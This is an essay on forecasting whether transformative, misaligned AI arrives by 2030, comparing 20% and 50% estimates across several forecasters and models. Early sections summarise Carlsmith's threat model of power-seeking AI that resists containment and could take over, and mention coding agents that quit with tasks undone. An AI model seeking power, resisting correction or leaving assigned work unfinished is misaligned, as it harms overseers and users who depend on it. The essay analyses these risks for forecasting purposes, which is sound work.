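# The probability of transformative misaligned AI by 2030, and what changes if it is 20% or 50%

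## What is being estimated

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation, such as a system that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or one that doubled the rate of technological progress. AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Forecasters who follow the field put the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, four years from now, at anywhere from a few per cent to more than half, and they also disagree about how likely it is to arrive misaligned. The figures 20% and 50% represent much of the debate about when it will arrive. People disagree about this partly because they are estimating the probability of different events.

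### Transformative, misaligned, power-seeking

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, originally defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Because readers kept picturing something smaller, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars.

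Karnofsky's wording describes an effect on the world, whereas the definition at the head of this section describes an ability. Anyone who wants safeguards in place before a dangerous system exists needs to know when the ability will arrive, and its effects may take years to appear in economic statistics. The phrase "were it misaligned" sets a threshold for a system's power, whatever its aims, so a perfectly obedient system with enough power to take over would meet it.

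The threshold is vague, and its two examples could happen at different times, since technological progress might double before any system could overpower a government. People may well argue for years over whether a given system has crossed the threshold. A more precise question would be easier to settle, but forecasters would then have to work out how the event they are forecasting relates to the danger.

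Misalignment includes small failings as well as large ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety organisation's chief scientist, describes coding agents that stopped work with parts of a task undone. He calls this mundane misalignment, and it wasted his time but put nobody in danger.

Power-seeking, the more worrying kind of behaviour, means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction as a means to other aims. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that it might appear without anyone designing it. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to seek it. Such a system might also resist people's efforts to contain it, which he contrasts with spilled nuclear material, which is hard to clean up but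 does not resist.

Carlsmith restricts the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining power would achieve. An AI could do a great deal of valuable work without planning in this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose label for AI of roughly human breadth. A system might qualify as AGI on economic grounds and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns.

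### Arrival, misaligned arrival and catastrophe

The arrival probability is the chance that transformative AI exists by a stated date, aligned or not. The probability of misaligned arrival is smaller, because it also requires the AI to be misaligned and to seek power. The probability of catastrophe is smaller again, since the attempt has to succeed and people have to fail to correct it. In symbols:

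P(misaligned arrival) = P(arrival) × P(misaligned and power-seeking, given arrival)

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned arrival) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned arrival)

The probability of misaligned arrival is the probability of arrival multiplied by the conditional misalignment probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the conditional probability is 30% and that misaligned arrival leads to catastrophe 40% of the time. An arrival probability of 20% then gives a 6% chance of misaligned arrival and a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. An arrival probability of 50% gives a 15% chance of misaligned arrival and a 6% chance of catastrophe. Both chances are two and a half times as high in the second case, provided that early-arriving AI is as likely to be misaligned as the conditional probability assumes. The 2030 date applies to arrival, so a disaster that began with a system built in 2030 might unfold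 later.

When people compare 20% with 50%, they almost always mean the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030, whether or not it is misaligned. A 50% chance of misaligned arrival by then would be a far more extreme claim. With the illustrative 30% above, even certain arrival would give only a 30% chance of misaligned arrival. Carlsmith's headline estimate, about 5% at first and later above 10%, is for existential catastrophe by 2070, which is a different event with a deadline forty years later.

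### Milestones

When someone in the field mentions timelines, the reply is often "timelines to what?", as a post in the newsletter Multiplier notes. Few forecasters directly estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Most pick a milestone that is closer to something measurable, and the milestones differ in what must happen to reach them.

Automation of AI research attracts the most attention, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything after it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, includes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that makes all human researchers obsolete. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, has used a looser test. She counts AI research as fully automated if firing the leading AI company's whole technical staff would slow progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Greenblatt's version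 allows a slowdown of about 5%.

The remote-work milestone comes from *AI Timelines* (2023), in which Habryka asked three forecasters in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. He chose the question to bring out their differences, and warned that it was "very far from a perfect operationalization of AI risk".

| Milestone | What has to be true | What may still be missing |
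|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | AI can run research and development at an AI company with little or no loss from removing the humans: under 25% in Planned Obsolescence, about 5% for Redwood Research, none for AI Futures Project | Expert skill in other fields; control of robots, factories and chip supply |
| AI at or above the level of top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI at least equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project) | Physical work; adoption by firms and governments |
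| Replacement of 99% of remote jobs | AI is able to do the jobs that people performed fully remotely in 2023 (Habryka) | Actual replacement of workers; work on site; skill beyond that of ordinary professionals |
| Transformative AI | AI is able to change civilisation, for example to take over if misaligned | Superiority in every field; visible effects on the economy |

Two different probabilities can both be right if they are for different rows of this table. A forecaster could give full automation of AI research a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and transformative AI a 20% chance by the same date. If transformative AI requires automated research first, these estimates imply a 40% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, given that the automation happens by then. Her estimates would be inconsistent only if she gave transformative AI the higher probability.

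Even similar definitions can produce different forecasts. In spring 2026 Greenblatt put 30% on what he calls parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% on full automation by then. Parity means a company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

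A forecaster's timelines can be shorter than someone else's for one milestone and longer for another. Commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Greenblatt compared his dates with those of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. He expected automated coding sooner than Lifland did, but AI at the level of top experts later.

Forecasters can also misunderstand each other when some are predicting a capability and others its effects. Sarma and colleagues, whose review for the research organisation RAND was drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, separate the existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the onset of measurable change in society. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after adoption, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two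 months, so the old lags may not apply. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be correct. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his figure for the automation of an AI company was the chance that the capability would exist, whether or not anyone fully deployed it. His 2026 forecasts also mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI development, which could delay the capability itself.

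Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Habryka's three forecasters answered the same question about remote jobs with medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. The wording of a question can also change answers by more than the difference in meaning seems to justify. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues link the later date to the economic deployment that full automation would require. But machines that outperform humans at every task would seem able to do every job, so some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people respond to questionnaires.

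### Dates, medians and annual rates

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached, not a deadline. The cumulative probability for a given date is the chance that the event has happened by then, so it cannot fall as the date moves later. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. Someone who gives even odds by the end of 2030 therefore has a median at the end of 2030, and puts the other 50% on the event coming later or never. Researchers can ask survey respondents for the probability by a fixed year or the year for a fixed probability. The AI Futures Project notes that the choice of format made a huge difference to the answers of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

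From here on, "by 2030" means by the end of 2030. The phrase can also mean before 1 January 2030, which would leave three years from December 2026 rather than four.

To compare 20% with 50% over the same four years, it helps to turn each into an annual rate: the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. Let the rate be r and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through one year without arrival is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The cumulative probability of arrival is whatever remains:

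P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For P = 20% and n = 4, (1 − r)⁴ = 0.8, so the annual rate r is about 5.4%. For P = 50%, (1 − r)⁴ = 0.5, so r is about 15.9%. Dividing 50% by four gives 12.5%, which is too low because each year's rate applies only to cases where arrival hasn't already happened.

The same formula extends each forecast beyond 2030.

| By the end of | Annual rate of 5.4% | Annual rate of 15.9% |
|---|---|---|
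| 2027 | 5% | 16% |
| 2028 | 11% | 29% |
| 2029 | 15% | 41% |
| 2030 | 20% | 50% |
| 2035 | 39% | 79% |
| 2040 | 54% | 91% |

At 5.4% a year, the cumulative probability takes about 12.4 years to reach 50%, which puts the median in 2039. At 15.9% a year, the median falls at the end of 2030. So someone who says 20% and someone who says 50% differ by a factor of about three in the annual rate and by about eight and a half years in the median. "By 2030" can mean by the start or the end of the year, and the 2029 row shows how much this matters. A person who says 41% and means the start may hold the same opinion as a person who says 50% and means the end. The row also gives the probability of arrival in 2028 to 2030 if 2027 passes without arrival and the annual rate stays the same.

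In real forecasts, the rate changes over time. Investment and computing power have been growing fast and may run into limits, which would lower the rate after a few years. AI that speeds up AI research would raise it. Lifland's distribution for the full automation of coding, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, had 10% of its probability before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032, and 90% by 2085. Those points imply an average rate of about 7% a year at the start, 11% a year from mid-2027 to mid-2032, and 3% a year after that. A constant rate with the same median would have reached 90% by about 2048.

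Two people can therefore agree on 20% by the end of 2030 but have medians decades apart. One might think that current methods will either succeed soon or stall, so the rate would fall sharply after 2030. The other might expect steady progress towards a threshold in the mid-2030s, with the rate rising each year.

Because of the long right tail, subtracting one milestone's median date from another's also overstates the likely warning time between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI at the level of top experts are about three and a half years apart. Yet if parity comes before 2035, his median estimate of the time between the two is only about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and those chances compound, which pushes the later median further out. Early parity also tends to be followed by fast progress.

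## The case for about even odds by 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project, is the forecaster most people associate with early dates. He forecasts when top-expert AI will arrive, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, he thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

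That distribution has 28% before January 2029, 35% in the next US presidential term, 13% in the term after that and 24% later still. These shares imply an annual rate of about 11% up to January 2029, 15% in the next term and 10% in the one after. The 15% rate is close to the 15.9% a year that gives even odds over four years. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

### From automated coding to top-expert AI

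The argument for such early dates depends on AI automating AI research. AI would first take over coding at the companies that develop it, and then the rest of their research. This would speed up progress enough to reach transformative AI within a few years.

AI gets good at coding first because a computer can check the results. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, explains that developers can have a model attempt a programming problem many times and reinforce whatever worked. Better models also make fewer mistakes per step, which matters in long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing a hundred-step task without error from 37% to 90%. Wiblin thinks this is why coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025, without any new kind of method.

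In early 2026 Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, set AI agents to work on two software projects that might each take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two on instructions, and the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. The agents wrote their own tests and revised the software until it did better on them, so a bad early decision rarely ruined the project.

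An agent that can always find and fix its mistakes could in principle finish a task of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the time horizon on such tasks to come more easily than the last. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to nearly twice that.

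Research is harder to automate than coding. Large experiments are expensive, so researchers need good judgement about which ones to run, known as research taste. Greenblatt also gave his agents a research task where earlier work had already made the easy gains. They made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, mostly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. At the current pace, he thinks AI is at least several years from matching top experts' taste. He still expects large speed-ups before then, because much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that a fast engineer could do. But research isn't fully automated if people still have to supply the ideas.

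Brendan Halstead, who forecasts alongside Kokotajlo and Lifland at the AI Futures Project, is more optimistic about AI's research taste. He cites preliminary results from a new organisation, P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But those results cover tasks with checkable answers, where AI is already strongest. Wiblin warns that AI could master the messy, long-running parts of research many years after it masters coding. This is the weakest step in the case for 2030, because every later step depends on AI doing all of the research.

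Only thousands of people work on the most advanced models. If AI does take over the whole job, it could add the equivalent of millions more, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI research could improve the AI that does it. Efficiency gains let the same chips produce more research on tasks AI can already do, while capability gains let AI do new tasks. The tasks AI still can't do eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. If research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions and AI does 90% of the work instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast, because people still have to do the other 10%. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times as fast. Progress can keep accelerating only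 if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly.

The other obstacle is diminishing returns, since good ideas get harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that two feedback loops can outweigh this. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. AI could change civilisation long before that point, but six years from 2028 is 2034, so the simulation is compatible with transformative AI arriving after 2030.

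The last step is from automated research to top-expert AI. Greenblatt's median estimate is that this takes about 1.75 years from research parity, so parity would have to come by about March 2029 for top-expert AI to have an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project slowed this step somewhat in its model, because a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. Lifland's own estimate is faster than the model's because he expects AI to speed up chip design and manufacturing as well, an effect the model leaves out.

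### The forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The project shortened its timelines slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its blog listed no later update as of 24 November.

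| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Top-expert AI | Median 2030 | March 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 years | Spring 2026 |

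Of the four, only Kokotajlo clearly puts the chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2030 at 50% or higher. A reader commenting on the August update noted that Kokotajlo's median was then less than two and a half years away, meaning before early 2029.

Greenblatt's figures imply slightly less than even odds of full automation of AI research by the end of 2030. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he put his 25% point in mid-2028 and his median in early 2031, and he soon moved his forecast a little later. His median for top-expert AI is about three and a half years after his median for research parity, which puts it around mid-2034. Lifland's median for top-expert AI is between mid-2030, his date for the automated coder, and Greenblatt's date of around mid-2034.

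Halstead's two figures imply about a 65% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030, if the annual rate is constant between them. Top-expert AI would have to follow by the same date in about three-quarters of those cases for its odds to be even.

This group's forecasts therefore support a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030 only with a further assumption, although Kokotajlo's own forecast supports it without one. The assumption could be that AI could overpower governments or double the rate of technological progress before it matches top experts at everything, or that the step from automated research to top-expert AI will take months.

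The project's dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters did not make this clear until August. If the probability of arrival by 2030 is 50% under that assumption, and there is a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that would push arrival past 2030, the overall probability is 40%.

### How the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts

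The project's forecasters model the growth of effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In their model, growth speeds up as AI does more of the research. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires, which they do in three ways.

The original method extrapolates the time horizons that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures on software tasks. The forecaster has to choose the horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder. In April Kokotajlo cut his choice from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thought horizons were doubling every four months. At that pace, the lower threshold alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The project concedes that nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon is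 enough.

The forecasters now give most weight to coding speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance makes a company's software engineers faster. A factor of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Let u be today's factor, U the factor at which an automated coder exists, and d the time in which the excess doubles. The time remaining is then:

t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

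Kokotajlo's median inputs are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4, as in an April survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |
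| Speed-up today is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated coder needs a factor of 32, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |

The doubling time matters most over this range, and the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed that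 growth was slower.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of about 40 benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue such a company would have when it first built an automated coder. They then assume that revenue currently grows five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold. Some slowdown seems unavoidable, since Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's growth in the first half of 2026 continued, its revenue would equal today's world GDP in early 2028. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

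Each forecaster weights the three methods and then adjusts the combined result by judgement. Halstead lowers the model's 70% for January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. His experience with an earlier version of the model supports this, since that version gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone and he now thinks his own median of 2030 was closer. Kokotajlo moves his date a month earlier because events have closely followed AI 2027, the scenario he and his colleagues published in April 2025.

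### Whether the model only restates its authors' guesses

METR's measurements and company revenues are data, but the thresholds, the present speed-up, the future growth rates, the weights and the final adjustments rest partly or wholly on judgement. A sceptic can therefore fairly object that the model's outputs restate what its authors already believed. They acknowledge that they may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before he set his inputs for that method.

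Their best reply is that modelling has changed their minds. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved their median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence did. That would be odd if the model merely recorded opinions they already held. It also means that the next improvement could move the median by years again, and the medians that correspond to 20% and 50% are only about eight and a half years apart.

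Kokotajlo adds that his three methods gave nearly the same date, although he chose the inputs before calculating the results. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three independent forecasts would. He chose all the inputs himself, and speed-up, revenue and time horizons have all risen with the same wave of coding agents. If those agents stop improving, all three methods will probably be wrong in the same direction. The forecasters also rely on one another. Kokotajlo took his doubling time partly from Greenblatt and Lifland, and his estimate of the present speed-up draws on a private figure from Greenblatt.

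Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, yet their dates have not converged. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, one author agreed that it was somewhat concerning, and another said it was causing him more and more angst. The model's results depend so heavily on its inputs that it is most useful for showing which inputs matter. Anyone who disagrees with the inputs can enter different numbers on the project's website. A sceptic who changes only the doubling time, from five months to ten, still gets an automated coder in early 2030.

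### Laboratory leaders and the September 2026 paper

Some leaders of AI companies have given even earlier dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

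OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher is March 2028. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated from end to end in the present era.

These people see unreleased models and know their companies' plans, but they also have a commercial interest in predicting early dates. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending perhaps $600 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, and would need about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. Investors are more likely to pay for this if they expect AI to transform the economy soon. Some have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing AI self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

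The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers' predictions because, if nobody inside the companies expected automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Kokotajlo does not share their commercial stake. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and so gave up millions of dollars in equity, according to 80,000 Hours.

Several people from these companies joined academics in a public warning in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress are compressed into months or less. As evidence that automation is under way, they cite Anthropic's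 figure that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision. They think that within two years AI could mostly automate research projects that last months, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors consider an intelligence explosion uncertain because hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity. They and their co-authors want auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reporting on how much research AI is doing, and a way to halt high-stakes experiments.

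Commercial interest doesn't easily explain why company scientists would ask governments to restrain their own employers' research. But GovAI's summary says only that "some experts" think full automation is possible within the next few years. Someone could sign that statement whether they put the chance of full automation by 2030 at 20% or 50%.

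## The case for about one in five by 2030

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date. Informed people still disagree after years of argument, so he thinks a sensible person's probability distribution for the date should be wide enough to cover their views.

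### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues from disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and reason equally well. When two peers disagree, each turns out to have seen things more clearly about half the time. A forecaster who puts nearly all her probability on the next few years treats many of her peers as almost certainly wrong, which is far too confident given those odds. Her peers also draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, which no single person is well placed to judge.

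Most forecasters are also very unsure. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers more than two decades, and Ord cites a set of leading estimates from 2023 in which every forecast had at least 50 years between a 10% and a 90% chance. He suspects that people often disagree because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, his own distribution supports both the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and the claim that 10 to 20 years is more likely.

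His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. Those figures imply that, if it hasn't already arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year averages about 3.5% until March 2029, 6% from then until 2038, and 2% after that. His five-year period ends in March 2031, but the same distribution gives about an 18% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

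Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over if misaligned and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Anyone who thinks either condition is enough should give a somewhat higher probability.

Disagreement is a reason for forecasters to be less certain, but it doesn't determine where they should centre their distributions, so a broad distribution doesn't have to put 20% on the next four years. Kokotajlo's is broad and has a median of 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He deliberately leaves room for sceptics who expect AI to spread like an ordinary technology, but his figures still imply about 37% by the end of 2030, though for an easier milestone than Ord's.

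Ord's later median comes partly from his own view of the technology. In a July 2026 interview, he gave the same median and said that transformative AI within nine months was unlikely but that he couldn't rule it out. He said that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many further layers of ability remain. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and machines took that over without ending mathematics. AI may take over proofs too, but people might still have to choose the questions and invent the theories.

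Like Wiblin, he doubted that AI's success in coding would carry over quickly to work that a computer can't check. An AI learning to run a café by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate with no experience, and he guessed that it could take six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

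He thinks AI could still improve explosively if AI research mainly consists of making small changes and keeping the ones that help. If research depends on rare new concepts, automating the routine work will speed it up much less. Someone who accepts his argument from disagreement but thinks small changes are enough could reasonably give a much higher figure than one in five.

### What averaging gives

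A mixture is a weighted average of several people's distributions, where each weight is the chance that the person's view is the right one. Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three forecasts that Habryka collected in 2023. The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 50%, 15% and 5%. With equal weights, the mixture gives:

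(50% + 15% + 5%) / 3 ≈ 23%

The result depends mostly on the weight given to the forecaster who says 50%.

| Weight on 50% | Weight on 15% | Weight on 5% | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 14% |

If the other two forecasters share the remaining weight equally, the mixture is 10% plus 40% times the weight on the early forecaster. This is 20% when she has a quarter of the weight, and 50% only when she has all of it. The sceptics' exact figures matter much less, since doubling the lowest forecast from 5% to 10% raises the equally weighted mixture by less than two percentage points.

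Mixtures also tend to have long tails. Suppose each of the three forecasters expects a constant annual rate. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2030, the early forecaster looks less credible, and her weight should fall from 33% to 22%. The mixture then gives an 18% chance of arrival in the next four years, down from 23% in the first four, even though no forecaster has changed her annual rate. The original mixture's median arrival date is late 2040, about three years later than the median for a constant rate that also gives 23% for the first four years.

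### The Metaculus forecasts

About 1,900 people have answered the main question about general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. To count as general AI, a single system must pass several tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, includes a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, the system must also be able to assemble a model Ferrari and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming.

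The table follows the Metaculus community's answers to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The last column assumes a constant annual rate between the published points.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle 50% of the distribution | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 53% |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 38% |
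| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 38% |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 51% |

The median date moved later by about three years during 2025. It then barely changed until June 2026, when Metaculus still showed 2033, and moved earlier by more than two years over the next four months.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), another Metaculus question, has easier criteria. In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027. It had moved to June 2028 by June 2026, and to September 2027 by October 2026. In that last forecast, a quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either many users thought that some system already met the criteria, or they hadn't updated their predictions.

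The largest average available gives about even odds by 2030, not one in five. But the general AI question is about a different event from Ord's. A system could pass every test on the list without being able to overpower a government. Another might double the pace of research but fail to assemble the model car.

Superintelligence is closer than weakly general AI to what Ord is forecasting. Metaculus users' median forecast is that it will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, with a one in four chance that it takes more than 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, but medians don't add exactly, so the combined median is probably in the early 2030s, still well before Ord's 2038. However, only 357 people answered the question about the gap, and they may not be typical of the 1,800 who answered the one about weakly general AI.

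### When averaging is justified

In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt writes that deferring to other experts doesn't push his timelines back by much. It widens his distribution a bit and makes his median correspondingly later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival. He concedes that there is no consensus and that the arguments for his view are not clear-cut. He also points out that he formed his views by talking to a wide range of people, so they already include some deference, and averaging them with those people's forecasts would count the same opinions twice.

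The early forecaster in the invented example could make the same reply by giving her own view 80% of the weight, which would leave her at 42%. To justify that weight, she would need a reason to think she is better placed to judge than the others.

Recent forecasting records give her some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had reached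 94% by September.

Some forecasters did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to a survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but fairly close on most of the other benchmarks.

These results are a reason to give early forecasters more weight. If recent progress was twice as likely on the early forecaster's view as on either of the others', her weight should rise from a third to a half, and the mixture from 23% to 30%. If it was four times as likely, the mixture should rise to 37%. The evidence probably doesn't justify a much larger increase, because benchmark scores over 18 months are a limited test of a forecast about civilisation. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected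 no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so sceptics who shared that expectation but underestimated the benchmarks haven't clearly been proved wrong.

Forecasters also influence one another and react to the same news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the published medians of well-known forecasters. Many of them moved later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Fifteen forecasts that respond to the same few model releases contain much less information than fifteen independent ones, and averaging them won't remove an error they all share. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next update should make it now, and the FutureSearch post describes roughly that sense of knowing which way the next update will go.

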